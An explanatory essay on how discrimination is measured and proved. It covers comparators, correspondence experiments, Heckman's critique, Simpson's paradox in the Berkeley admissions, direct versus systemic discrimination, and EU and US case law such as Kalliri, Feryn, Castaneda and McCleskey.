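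The tester could add the region to the model, but would then have to decide how much of its effect to attribute to race. If racist housing policies kept non-white families in the poor regions, part of the effect of region is also an effect of race, but if the families moved there for other reasons, it may not be. Someone who wants to know what the applicant's marks would have been if he had been white therefore needs to know why the families came to live where they did, which can't be learned from the applicants' marks.

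A tester could derive a different comparator from the same data by matching Clara's rank among women to the same rank among men, instead of adding a fixed number of papers to her total. If she had published more papers than 70 per cent of the women at her career stage, her comparator would be a man who had published more papers than 70 per cent of the men at that stage. This avoids impossible records, since the comparator's total always falls within the range that men achieve. But it assumes that Clara would have held the same rank if she were a man, which nobody can observe either.

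Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no model can be treated as the ground truth, and regard a model as a view that the people involved have agreed on. This could work well when a university and its staff are redesigning a tenure rule together. In a lawsuit, however, the parties have opposite interests and may never agree. U's expert could propose a model in which motherhood reduced Clara's output by one paper, while her own expert could propose one in which it reduced her output by eight.

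A tester can narrow such a dispute by reporting the results with both comparators and calculating how large an adjustment would change the decision. The non-white applicant with a score of 19.36 needs another 1.44 points to reach the cut-off, and the full adjustment gives him 1.99. His adjusted comparator would therefore get in if race accounted for more than about 72 per cent of the estimated effect on each mark. The applicant and the law school could argue about whether it accounts for that much without agreeing on an exact figure.

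## Measuring the difference in outcomes

After choosing a comparator, the tester estimates *δ*, the comparator's probability of the outcome minus the complainant's. One pair of decisions isn't enough to do this. Álvarez and Ruggieri compare it to checking whether a coin is fair with a single throw.

Suppose an employer calls back 30 per cent of men with a certain record and 20 per cent of women with the same record, so *δ* is 10 percentage points. A tester sends in one man and one woman. If the two decisions are independent, only the man will hear back in 24 per cent of such pairs, only the woman in 14 per cent, and both or neither in the remaining 62 per cent. With a fair employer who calls back a quarter of each sex, only the man will hear back in 19 per cent of pairs. A single pair in which only the man hears back is therefore nearly as likely with the fair employer as with the biased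 one.

Using more pairs reduces the effect of luck on the estimate of *δ*. With 100 pairs, the estimate would typically be wrong by about 6 points, too much to tell the two employers apart reliably. With 1,000 pairs, the typical error would fall to about 2 points.

A tester with few decisions has to rely on strong assumptions, for example that U always makes the same decision about the same number of papers.

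### Experiments with invented applicants

Few employers receive a thousand applications from men and women with matching records, so researchers create them in a CV study, also called a correspondence study. They write applications from fictitious applicants, add names that suggest one group or another, and count the employers' replies. Because they assign the names at random, the two sets of applicants differ on average only in what their names convey to the employer.

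The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* The two economists sent nearly 5,000 CVs in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with distinctively white names and 6.45 per cent of those with distinctively Black names. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white applicants, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black applicants.

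Bertrand and Mullainathan could describe a labour market but not a particular employer, because they sent only a few CVs to each. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), designed a much larger experiment to find out which companies discriminate:

1. They chose 108 large American companies and looked for up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties.
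2. For each vacancy they prepared eight applications, with randomly chosen local schools, previous jobs and other details.
3. They divided the eight into four pairs. In each pair, one applicant got a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A first name qualified if more than 90 per cent of the people who have it belong to that race.
4. They left a day or two between pairs so that employers would be less likely to notice the experiment.
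5. They recorded whether the company tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.
6. They subtracted the contact rate for Black names from the rate for white names, first for all the companies together and then for each one.

The final sample contained 83,643 applications. Companies contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. After adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics, Kline and colleagues estimated a gap of 2.1 percentage points. They also compared first names within the same race and sex, since some names might suggest a poorer family than others. They found no significant differences, which makes it more plausible that employers were responding to race.

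Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost identical contact rates overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A tester who pooled all the companies would have estimated a *δ* close to zero for sex and missed the discrimination against men at some companies and against women at others.

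#### Differences and ratios

*δ* is a difference between two rates, but a ratio can give a different impression of the same data. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, a Black applicant's chance of hearing from the company was 8 per cent lower than a white applicant's, while the chance of hearing nothing was only 3 per cent higher. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) reports that American courts mainly compare success rates, the Court of Justice of the European Union has focused more on the ratio of refusals, and British legislation mentions the difference.

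The choice between percentage points and percentages also affects comparisons between studies. Kline and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Agan and Starr with a gap of 2.4 percentage points, close to their own. Employers had replied to far fewer of Agan and Starr's applicants, so that gap was 23 per cent of the Black contact rate, compared with 9 per cent in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Someone who reads only the percentages might conclude that discrimination had more than halved.

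#### More recent evidence

Researchers have now run enough CV studies to compare countries, markets and periods. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large meta-analysis, combined 2,928 estimates from experiments on hiring and on renting homes. Racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15 per cent stronger in hiring than in renting. If minority tenants received 80 replies for every 100 sent to other tenants, minority job applicants would receive about 69 for every 100 sent to other applicants. A check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, roughly halved this difference. People from poor backgrounds faced more discrimination in renting than in hiring, perhaps because landlords worry about unpaid rent.

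Discrimination may also vary with the state of the economy. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalysed 283 studies with about 1.4 million applications. In Western Europe, discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities rose when unemployment was high, and discrimination against older workers showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that employers can replace the good applicants they reject more easily when many others are available. Lippens found no such pattern for race or gender in North America. A European employer who passes a test during a boom might therefore fail the same test in a recession.

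The average gap between men and women is often close to zero. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 American studies with 243,202 applications and found no statistically significant discrimination overall. As with Kline and colleagues' companies, the results varied around the average. In occupations where most workers are women, white women received more callbacks than white men, but Black women had no such advantage over Black men.

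### Heckman's criticism

The economist James Heckman, first with Peter Siegelman in 1993 and then in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), argued that identical CVs don't guarantee a fair test. A CV leaves out much of what an employer cares about. Even if employers believe that men and women with the same CV are equally able on average, they may be less certain about one group's ability than the other's. This difference in certainty can by itself create a gap in callbacks or hide an existing one.

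For example, suppose an employer wants workers whose ability is at least 70 points, whatever their sex. A CV tells him the average ability of people with that record. He thinks that men's abilities vary around this average with a standard deviation of 10 points and women's with a standard deviation of 20, perhaps because he has employed few women. If abilities follow a bell curve, he will estimate these chances that an applicant is good enough:

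| Average ability of people with this CV | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 16% | 31% |
| 80 points | 84% | 69% |

An employer might require 70 points of ability from every applicant but expect ability to vary more among women than among men. Among applicants with a weak CV, he would think women more likely to reach 70, because only an unusually able applicant would, and he expects more women to be unusual. Among applicants with a strong CV, he would think women less likely to reach 70, because more of them might be unusually weak. If he calls back the applicants who seem most likely to reach 70, researchers who sent weak CVs would report discrimination against men, and researchers who sent strong ones would report discrimination against women.

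The gap can also disappear when the standards differ. If the employer required 80 points from women and 70 from men, a woman with the weaker CV would have a 16 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the same as a man with that CV. An experiment with weak CVs would then find no gap.

The economist David Neumark proposed a statistical correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), which requires researchers to send CVs of varying quality. In the example, moving from the weaker CV to the stronger one raises a man's chance by 68 points and a woman's by only 38, which shows that the employer is less certain about women. Researchers can then estimate what the gap would be if the employer were equally certain about both. When Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, he still found discrimination against Black applicants. Neumark and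 Rich later applied the correction to a range of earlier experiments in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019). The housing results held up, but in about half of the labour-market cases the estimate fell to nearly zero or lost statistical significance.

The correction assumes that employers value a better CV equally whoever sends it. If an employer gives Black applicants less credit for the same experience, this will wrongly appear in the results as greater uncertainty about them, although many people would call it discrimination.

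A second reply is that the gap may arise as Heckman describes, but this does not excuse the employer. If an employer calls a man and ignores a woman with the same CV because of what he believes about women in general, he has still treated her worse because of her sex. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as opposed to taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike. Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated", since American employment law forbids both kinds. They expect courts to regard an argument about average productivity as a pretext.

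This second reply seems right about what a gap proves. Random assignment shows that the name affected the callbacks, even if Heckman's criticism is correct. But his criticism makes it risky to infer that the employer is prejudiced or that the gap would be the same for better or worse CVs. It also weakens the defence of an employer who points to an experiment that found no gap.

### From a firm to one applicant

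Kline and colleagues sent an average of fewer than 800 applications to each company, so chance could easily produce a gap of two or three percentage points at any one of them. They therefore estimated how widely the true gaps varied across all 108 companies and used that estimate to judge each one. They concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a method chosen so that they could expect at least 22 of the 23 conclusions to be correct. The gaps by sex favored men at some companies and women at others, and the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated by sex, a clothing retailer that discriminated against men.

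A positive result for one of these companies means that a Black name reduced the chance of a reply on average across its entry-level vacancies, not that every manager discriminated. Kline and colleagues calculated that at least 20 per cent of the vacancies at the 23 companies involved discrimination, so a Black applicant could have applied to one that didn't. The experiment also doesn't measure what happens after the first reply. A company could contact everyone equally and then reject Black applicants at interview.

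Even when discrimination is certain, it may not have changed the outcome for most rejected applicants. Across all the companies in the experiment, 77 of every 100 applicants with Black names received no reply. If a Black name never helped anyone, only about two of those 77 would have received a reply with a white name.

The proportion can be higher. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, ran a similar experiment at firms in the car industry, where Kline and colleagues had found the widest gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, a white name raised the callback rate from about 14 to about 27 per cent. On the same assumption, about 13 of every 86 rejected Black applicants would have received a callback under a white name. A rejected applicant could use this to show that the firm discriminates, but she would probably have been rejected under a white name too. To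 prove that discrimination made the difference in her own case, she would need evidence about how the firm handled her application.

Automated decision-makers make it easier to study one application, because a tester can submit it repeatedly with a different name, address or age. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, one altered copy shows whether that change matters. If its answers vary, repeated submissions give an estimate of *δ* for that applicant. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five language models, all since superseded, scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but Black men lower than comparable white men. The paper estimates that such differences could change an applicant's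 chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. An employer's own system may behave differently, since it may use another model and other instructions, so a complainant would need access to the system that rejected her. She would also have to decide what to alter, because changing only the name wouldn't reveal whether the system penalises employment gaps, which mothers are more likely to have.

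### Records and the Berkeley admissions

When an experiment isn't possible, the tester has to use records of real decisions. The groups in these records may differ in many ways besides the protected attribute, so analysts usually control for other characteristics by comparing people who share them. They then treat any remaining gap as possible discrimination. Romei and Ruggieri quote a warning from the sociologist Lincoln Quillian that this method is better for finding out how much of a gap the measured factors can account for than for identifying discrimination. The remaining gap may come from something nobody recorded.

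Controlling for a single factor can remove a gap in outcomes. About 8,400 men and 4,300 women applied to Berkeley's graduate programmes in 1973, and the admission rate was 9 percentage points higher for men. The gap disappeared when Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) compared applicants within departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men.

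The figures for the six largest departments, which the textbook *Statistics* by Freedman, Pisani and Purves made famous, show how this could happen:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
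| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. More than half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7 per cent of the women did. If the women had spread their applications across departments as the men did, and each department had still admitted women at its actual rate, about 52 per cent of them would have got in.

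Romei and Ruggieri describe splitting the figures in this way as a well-known defence strategy. They think the departmental figures are the correct ones for Berkeley because the committees that chose students worked within departments. The departmental figures are a good answer to the charge that the committees, as a whole, preferred men, but they aren't conclusive, because equal admission rates don't guarantee equal treatment. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been unusually well qualified. If 95 per cent of them had met the standard the department applied to men, its admission rate of 82 per cent for women would conceal discrimination against them.

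The departmental figures also don't show why so few women applied to A and B. Bickel and colleagues suggested that women's upbringing and schooling steered them towards crowded fields with less funding. If so, much of the unfairness occurred before anyone applied to Berkeley, and the admissions committees weren't mainly responsible. The university might still have contributed, for example if its staff had discouraged women from applying to department A. Comparing applicants within departments would then miss part of the discrimination.

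### Choosing what to control for

An invented firm makes the problem easier to see. It employs 100 men and 100 women who are equally productive. Their managers give a top rating to 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A committee then promotes half of those with a top rating and a tenth of the rest:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted with a top rating | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Promoted with a lower rating | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
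| All promotions | 34 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

A tester who compares men and women with the same rating will find that *δ* is zero, which shows that the committee treated people with equal ratings alike. A tester who compares equally productive men and women, whatever their ratings, will find, also correctly, that *δ* is 8 percentage points, which shows that the firm as a whole gave women a worse chance than equally productive men.

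Economists would call the rating a bad control for the second purpose, because the managers' discrimination may have affected it. Leaving it out is right here only because the men and women in the example are equally productive by assumption. With real records, the tester may know people's ratings but not their productivity. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women had in fact done outstanding work, the ratings would be accurate, and the 8-point gap would not show that the firm had treated equally productive people differently.

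#### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren and colleagues define three terms that describe these results. Direct discrimination is treating people from different groups differently when everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same. Total discrimination is the average difference in outcome between groups of people who are equally qualified by a standard the researcher chooses. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that comes from direct discrimination in other decisions. If the managers in the example underrated women because they were women, the committee's promotions involved no direct discrimination but 8 points of systemic discrimination.

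Both kinds can occur together. Suppose the committee also promotes only 40 per cent of women with a top rating, instead of half. Women then get 16 promotions with a top rating and 6 without, or 22 in all, and total discrimination rises to 12 points. To divide the total, the researcher calculates how each sex would have fared under the rule the committee applied to the other:

| | Men's ratings | Women's ratings |
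|---|---|---|
| Rule for men | 34 promotions | 26 promotions |
| Rule for women | 28 promotions | 22 promotions |

If everyone faced the rule for men, women would still get 8 fewer promotions because of the difference in ratings. Those 8 are the systemic part, and the remaining 4 are the direct part. If everyone faced the rule for women, each part would be 6. Bohren and colleagues allow both calculations, so a report that gives only one figure for each part should say which rule it used.

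The researcher also has to decide in what respect the people being compared are equally qualified. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. The first gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend it slightly less often to white patients. The second has patients give identical histories to a nurse, who writes the file, and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients who have the same cancer status and finds a large gap in favour of white patients. In the example, Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents had cancer, because their families had less contact with doctors.

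All three comparisons are valid. The first measures how doctors respond to a file, the second adds the effect of the nurse, and the third adds the effect of unequal knowledge about family history. The right choice depends on whose conduct is in question. A complaint about the doctor calls for the first, while a health authority that wants to know whether sick patients get screened equally needs the third.

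Bohren and colleagues apply the distinction to *Griggs*, the case about the employer that required a high-school education. Black and white employees with the same education had the same chance of a transfer, so a comparison that controlled for education would have found no difference. The disadvantage appears only in a comparison of people who could do the job equally well, which is what mattered to the Supreme Court.

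#### Measuring both parts

Ordinary CV studies measure only direct discrimination, because researchers give both groups the same CVs. To measure the systemic part as well, Bohren and colleagues developed the iterated audit, which follows the effects of one decision into the next. The 13-point gap at the car firms was for applicants without experience. The researchers then sent applications that listed one previous job, which raised callbacks by 10 points overall and reduced the racial gap to 4 points. But Black applicants were less likely to get a first job and gain this experience. Using these results, data on vacancies and a survey of hiring managers, the researchers estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic.

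In a second experiment, Bohren and colleagues used a language model to write recommendation letters for otherwise similar men and women, and the letters differed in wording. Hiring managers then rated three sets of applications: male names with letters written for men, female names with the same letters, and female names with letters written for women. Managers assigned wages 21 per cent higher to the first set than to the third. Wages for the first two sets, which had the same letters, did not differ significantly. This is one possible explanation for the small average gender gaps in CV studies, though it comes from a single experiment with artificial letters.

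An earlier draft of the article suggests that warning employers may not be enough. Bohren and colleagues gave hiring managers CVs in which Black applicants had less work experience, in line with the discrimination a previous study had measured. They told the managers about that study and how it had shaped the CVs. The managers still rated the Black applicants lower, and nearly all the difference in ratings came from experience rather than names.

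Under Bohren and colleagues' definition, a disadvantage passed on by a neutral rule is systemic discrimination only if it comes from direct discrimination in another decision. Clara's case for comparing herself with Vincent relied on six papers that she lost because of motherhood. If she lost them because she and her partner divided the child care unequally, the loss might support a legal claim of indirect discrimination. It would count as systemic discrimination only if the tester treated that division as a discriminatory decision and included it in the analysis. But if U had given mothers more teaching than fathers when they returned from leave, Clara could use its teaching records to argue that U had caused part of the gap itself, even if the tenure committee gave men and women with twelve papers the same chance of tenure.

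## Getting from evidence to a finding of discrimination

A tester can stop at an estimate of *δ* and a margin of error, but a court has to decide for one side, so it needs rules about what each side must show. Weerts and colleagues describe four elements of a discrimination claim under EU law. First, the defendant must have acted "on grounds of" some characteristic. Second, that characteristic must be a protected attribute, in an area of life that the law covers. Third, there must be evidence of less favourable treatment or, for indirect discrimination, of a particular disadvantage. Fourth, the defendant must lack an objective justification.

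A case about a height rule for the Greek police involved all four. In 2007 Maria-Eleni Kalliri applied to compete for entry to the police schools. Her local station returned her papers because she was 1.68 metres tall and a decree required every candidate, male or female, to be at least 1.70. An appeal court in Athens decided in her favour. Two ministers challenged that ruling, and Greece's Council of State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret EU law, which it did in *Kalliri* (2017). The Court of Justice explains what EU law means, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts.

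### On grounds of a protected attribute

The Court quickly ruled out direct discrimination, because the decree treated all applicants identically whatever their sex. That left indirect discrimination.

Dress codes are harder to classify. Suppose an employer bans all visible religious signs at work. If a court compares religious employees with non-religious ones, the ban doesn't affect many of the religious employees, which seems to rule out direct discrimination. But if it compares employees whose religion requires certain clothing with everyone else, the ban hurts only the first group. Critics fault the Court of Justice for not treating such bans as direct discrimination in *Achbita* and *Wabe*, two cases about headscarves. Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General, calls the neutrality of such bans "false neutrality". The choice of comparator affects whether a ban counts as direct discrimination,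 and therefore which defences the employer can use, even if the employee can show a disadvantage either way.

The law must also protect the attribute in the area concerned. In employment, EU directives cover race and ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only race, ethnic origin and sex. The directives therefore prohibit an employer from rejecting an applicant for being gay, but not a shopkeeper from turning away a gay customer, although national law may forbid both. Kalliri met this condition because entry to a police school counts as access to employment.

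A complainant can also fail because the disadvantage arises from two attributes together. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) discuss the case of David Parris in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. His pension scheme would support a surviving civil partner only if the couple had entered the partnership before he turned 60. He had been with his partner for 30 years, but civil partnerships became legal only when he was over 60. The Court considered his age and his sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to combine the two.

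### From a suspicion to a presumption

The burden of proof passes to the defendant once the complainant has raised a presumption of discrimination. This makes sense because the defendant usually has the files and knows how it made the decision. But the complainant still has to prove the facts that support the presumption. If Clara says that U gave tenure to a man with eleven papers, she has to show that he exists and that he had eleven papers.

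Wachter and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that can be enough: statistics, a common-sense assessment of a rule's likely effects, inferences from the circumstances, and situation tests. Courts don't always accept situation tests. Weerts and colleagues point out that, under the Court's case law, a defendant's lack of transparency can also help to shift the burden of proof.

#### A finding without a victim

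Feryn, a Belgian company, sold and installed up-and-over doors. One of its directors said publicly that the company needed fitters but could not employ "immigrants" because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although it had no rejected applicant to represent. The first judge dismissed the case. According to Equinet's *The Feryn case* (2009), the judge regarded the statements as "merely evidence of potential discrimination".

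The appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where Ireland and the United Kingdom argued that direct discrimination requires an identifiable complainant. The Court rejected this argument in *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008). The directive on racial equality aims at an inclusive labour market, and a public refusal to hire people of a certain origin is likely to stop them from applying. People who don't apply have no rejection to show a court.

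The Court held that such a statement constitutes direct discrimination in recruitment. It also held that the statement raises a presumption of a discriminatory recruitment policy, which the employer can rebut by showing that its actual practice is different. These holdings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the first concerns discouraging people from applying and the second concerns rejecting those who do. Evidence that Feryn had hired immigrant fitters would cast doubt on the claim that it rejected them, but it wouldn't undo the effect on anyone who had heard the director and decided not to apply.

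The Belgian court had also asked whether the employer could rebut the presumption by saying in the press that it no longer discriminated, or by pointing out that it had hired a Tunisian cleaner. The Court of Justice left the national court to judge whether the employer's evidence was enough. It also left each country to decide whether an equality body may sue without a complainant, which Belgian law allowed. Eurofound's *Landmark ECJ ruling discriminatory recruitment policies* reports that penalties must be effective even without an identifiable victim, and can include a formal finding of discrimination and publicity for it.

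#### Hypothetical comparators

Feryn's director supplied the comparison himself by saying whom the company would not hire. A complainant without such evidence may need a hypothetical comparator. EU law allows one, so her claim need not fail for lack of a real comparator. Goldberg complained that claims in American courts failed for that reason.

Wachter and colleagues find that courts differ in how readily they accept hypothetical comparisons. In *Jyske Finans*, the case about the extra identity check, the Court asked for "a specific concrete comparison" rather than a general abstract one. In *Maniero*, a man with a law degree from outside the EU challenged a scholarship open only to people who had passed a German law examination. The Court found no evidence that the condition affected some ethnic groups more than others. By contrast, a Swedish labour court accepted that a language requirement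 could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, although it found the requirement justified.

These rulings may still allow a hypothetical comparator. A court can imagine a specific Danish-born customer who applies for the same loan. The problem with the claim in *Jyske Finans* was instead the weak link between country of birth and ethnic origin.

### How large a disadvantage has to be

In *Kalliri*, the Greek court's finding that many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 metres was enough for the Court of Justice, which didn't ask for exact figures. With the heights that Thomsen assumed for his factory workers, about 92 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women would meet the Greek height requirement.

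Smaller gaps cause more trouble, because the Court has no fixed threshold. It uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". Weerts and colleagues and Wachter and colleagues give some of the figures it has considered:

| Case | Figure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Seymour-Smith* | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation | Did not appear to show that a considerably smaller share of women qualified |
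| *Schönheit* | 87.9% of part-time workers were women | Prima facie discrimination |
| *Gerster* | 87% of part-time workers were women | Prima facie discrimination |
| *Moreno* | 80% of the people affected were women | Prima facie discrimination |
| *Nolte* | 60% of the people affected were women | Probably insufficient, in the Advocate General's opinion |

*Seymour-Smith* compares the shares of men and women who met a condition, while the other cases give women's share of the people affected. That share can be misleading. If an organisation employs 900 women and 100 men, and a rule harms 10 per cent of each, 90 per cent of the people harmed will be women even though the rule affects both sexes equally. If the organisation employs 900 men and 100 women, and the rule harms 5 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, women will make up fewer than half of those harmed even though a woman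 is eight times as likely as a man to be harmed.

The Court also considers how long a gap has lasted. It discounts chance or short-term differences, but may accept a smaller gap as evidence if it has been persistent and fairly constant. This makes statistical sense, because a small difference that recurs every year is less likely to be due to chance.

### Whether the defendant can justify the rule

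A defendant can still win after the complainant has shown a particular disadvantage. To do so, it has to justify its rule under what lawyers call the proportionality test. In *Kalliri*, the Court of Justice took it in stages:

1. The Greek government said that the height rule enabled the police to do their work effectively. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim.
2. The Court doubted that the rule was appropriate. Arresting people may require physical force, but directing traffic or helping the public generally doesn't. Even if every officer needed to be physically capable, shorter people don't necessarily lack that capability.
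3. The Court also doubted that the rule was necessary. The police could test candidates' physical ability directly, which would put women at less of a disadvantage.

Greek practice also weakened the government's case. Until 2003 the police had accepted women from 1.65 metres, and Kalliri pointed out that the armed forces, port police and coast guard accepted them from 1.60. This is good evidence that shorter women can do such work. Separate height limits for men and women aren't an obvious model for a new rule, though, since a man of 1.68 metres could complain that the old police rule would have rejected him but accepted a woman of the same height. A physical test avoids this objection. It might still exclude more women than men, and the police would then have to show that officers needed the strength it measured.

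Oxford Human Rights Hub's *CJEU in Kalliri* connects the judgment with earlier cases in which the police and the army considered women unsuitable for handling firearms. The Court of Justice had found direct discrimination in those cases, and in *Kalliri* it applied similar reasoning to a rule that didn't mention women. The Greek court still had to make the final decision, but the judgment left it little room to uphold the rule.

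The required strength of the justification can vary. In *YS v NK*, the pension case, the Advocate General thought that the government needed less justification because the cut did not worsen the existing economic inequality between the sexes. By the same reasoning, U would need a stronger justification if its counting rule widened an existing gap between mothers and fathers.

### A pattern that proved discrimination

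American courts have relied more heavily on statistics. In Texas, judges used to appoint commissioners to choose candidates for the grand jury, which decides whether to charge someone with a serious crime. A grand jury in Hidalgo County indicted Rodrigo Partida in 1972, and after his conviction he argued that the commissioners had discriminated against Mexican-Americans like him. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977, reproduced by FindLaw).

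Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the county's population. Over eleven years, the county summoned 870 people as possible grand jurors, of whom 339, or 39 per cent, were Mexican-American. If the commissioners had drawn names at random from the population, the expected number would have been

870 × 0.791 ≈ 688.

Random draws vary around the expected number, and the standard deviation measures by how much:

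√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The actual number fell short by 349, or about 29 standard deviations. The Court observed that a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random once the difference exceeded two or three standard deviations. It put the probability of such a large shortfall, if selection were random, at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the whole population is the right group for comparison. Chief Justice Burger objected in his dissent that many residents could not have served, because Texas required grand jurors to be able to read and write. The majority replied with figures for people over 25 who had some schooling, of whom about 65 per cent were Mexican-American. The eleven-year shortfall remains enormous with this lower figure. But the choice of figure matters a great deal for a single list of 20 people, such as the one from which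 the court chose Partida's grand jury, which included 10 Mexican-Americans:

| Mexican-American share of the pool | Expected among 870 | Shortfall over eleven years | Chance of 10 or fewer on a random list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.1% | 688 | 29 standard deviations | 0.4% |
| 65% | 566 | 16 standard deviations | 12% |

With the lower figure, Partida's own list could easily have arisen by chance. This is partly why a pattern over several years is more convincing than one list. In a later case, a convicted man named Moultrie asked a court to focus on the grand jury of 1977, the only year in which its three jury commissioners had served together. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit refused in *Joseph Clemmie Moultrie, Appellant, v. Joseph R. Martin, Warden, et al., Appellees* (1982), because *Castaneda* required evidence over a significant period.

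Even a gap of 29 standard deviations shows only that the commissioners didn't choose at random from the population. Justice Powell made this point in his dissent, arguing that the shortfall could have had neutral causes and noting that three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were themselves Mexican-American. The majority held that a large gap and a highly subjective selection method were enough to presume intentional discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to Texas. Texas could have called the commissioners to explain how they chose people, but it never did. The majority also refused to assume that people don't discriminate against members of their own group. Powell was right about what the numbers show by themselves, but Texas was in a much better position than Partida to find a neutral explanation.

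### A pattern that didn't

Warren McCleskey, a Black man, received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), these were the shares of defendants who received the death penalty:

| | White victim | Black victim |
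|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Overall, 4 per cent of Black defendants and 7 per cent of white defendants received a death sentence. As with Berkeley's admissions, the pattern is not visible in the totals. The figures imply that about one in seven Black defendants were charged with killing a white person, compared with about four in five white defendants.

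Baldus then adjusted for other differences between the cases. In one model with 39 non-racial variables, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The defendant's race made little difference (a factor of 1.1). Baldus found the strongest effects in cases of middling severity, such as McCleskey's, where juries and prosecutors had a real choice.

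The trial judge had found several faults in the study, some more serious than others. One concerned *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. The judge took an *R*² of just under 0.5 to mean that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases, but *R*² doesn't count correct predictions. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still rejected McCleskey's claim, again by five votes to four.

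Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority gave several reasons why the study couldn't prove this. A pattern in the many decisions of one commission or employer can reveal its policy, but Baldus had combined the decisions of hundreds of juries. Each jury could consider almost anything about the crime and the defendant. Jurors can't testify about their reasons, and the Court thought it wrong to make prosecutors defend old decisions. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion.

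The first reason is the strongest. Kline and colleagues could name companies that discriminated because they had sent each company hundreds of applications, whereas McCleskey's jury decided one case. The other reasons are harder to reconcile with *Castaneda*. In that case, the Court treated the commissioners' wide discretion as support for an inference of discrimination and held their silence against the state. In *McCleskey*, it treated discretion as a reason to demand more evidence and did not hold the silence of jurors and prosecutors against the state.

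### From the group to the individual

One of McCleskey's own experts accepted that the models described average effects and couldn't show whether the victim's race had decided a particular case. But an average can still show how likely it is that race decided a case. Among cases of middling severity, 34.4 per cent of defendants whose victims were white received the death penalty, compared with 14.4 per cent of those whose victims were Black. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, and having a white victim never helped a defendant, then in every 100 white-victim cases, 20 of the 34.4 death sentences, or about 58 per cent, would have depended on the victim's race. Justice Brennan made much the same calculation in his dissent.

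If a court had asked only whether the victim's race had *more likely than not* made the difference, this would have been a serious argument. It would fail for most of the applicants in Kline and colleagues' experiment, because a white name would have helped only about two of every 77 whom the companies ignored. How much this kind of evidence shows about one person therefore depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary rate of bad outcomes.

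What the complainant has to prove also matters. In an indirect claim against a rigid rule, the group figures establish the disadvantage and the rule itself connects it to the complainant. The height rule disadvantaged women as a group, and the police rejected Kalliri because she was two centimetres too short, so she needed no probability to connect herself with the pattern. McCleskey faced no such rule, and had to show what was in the minds of people who had used their judgement.

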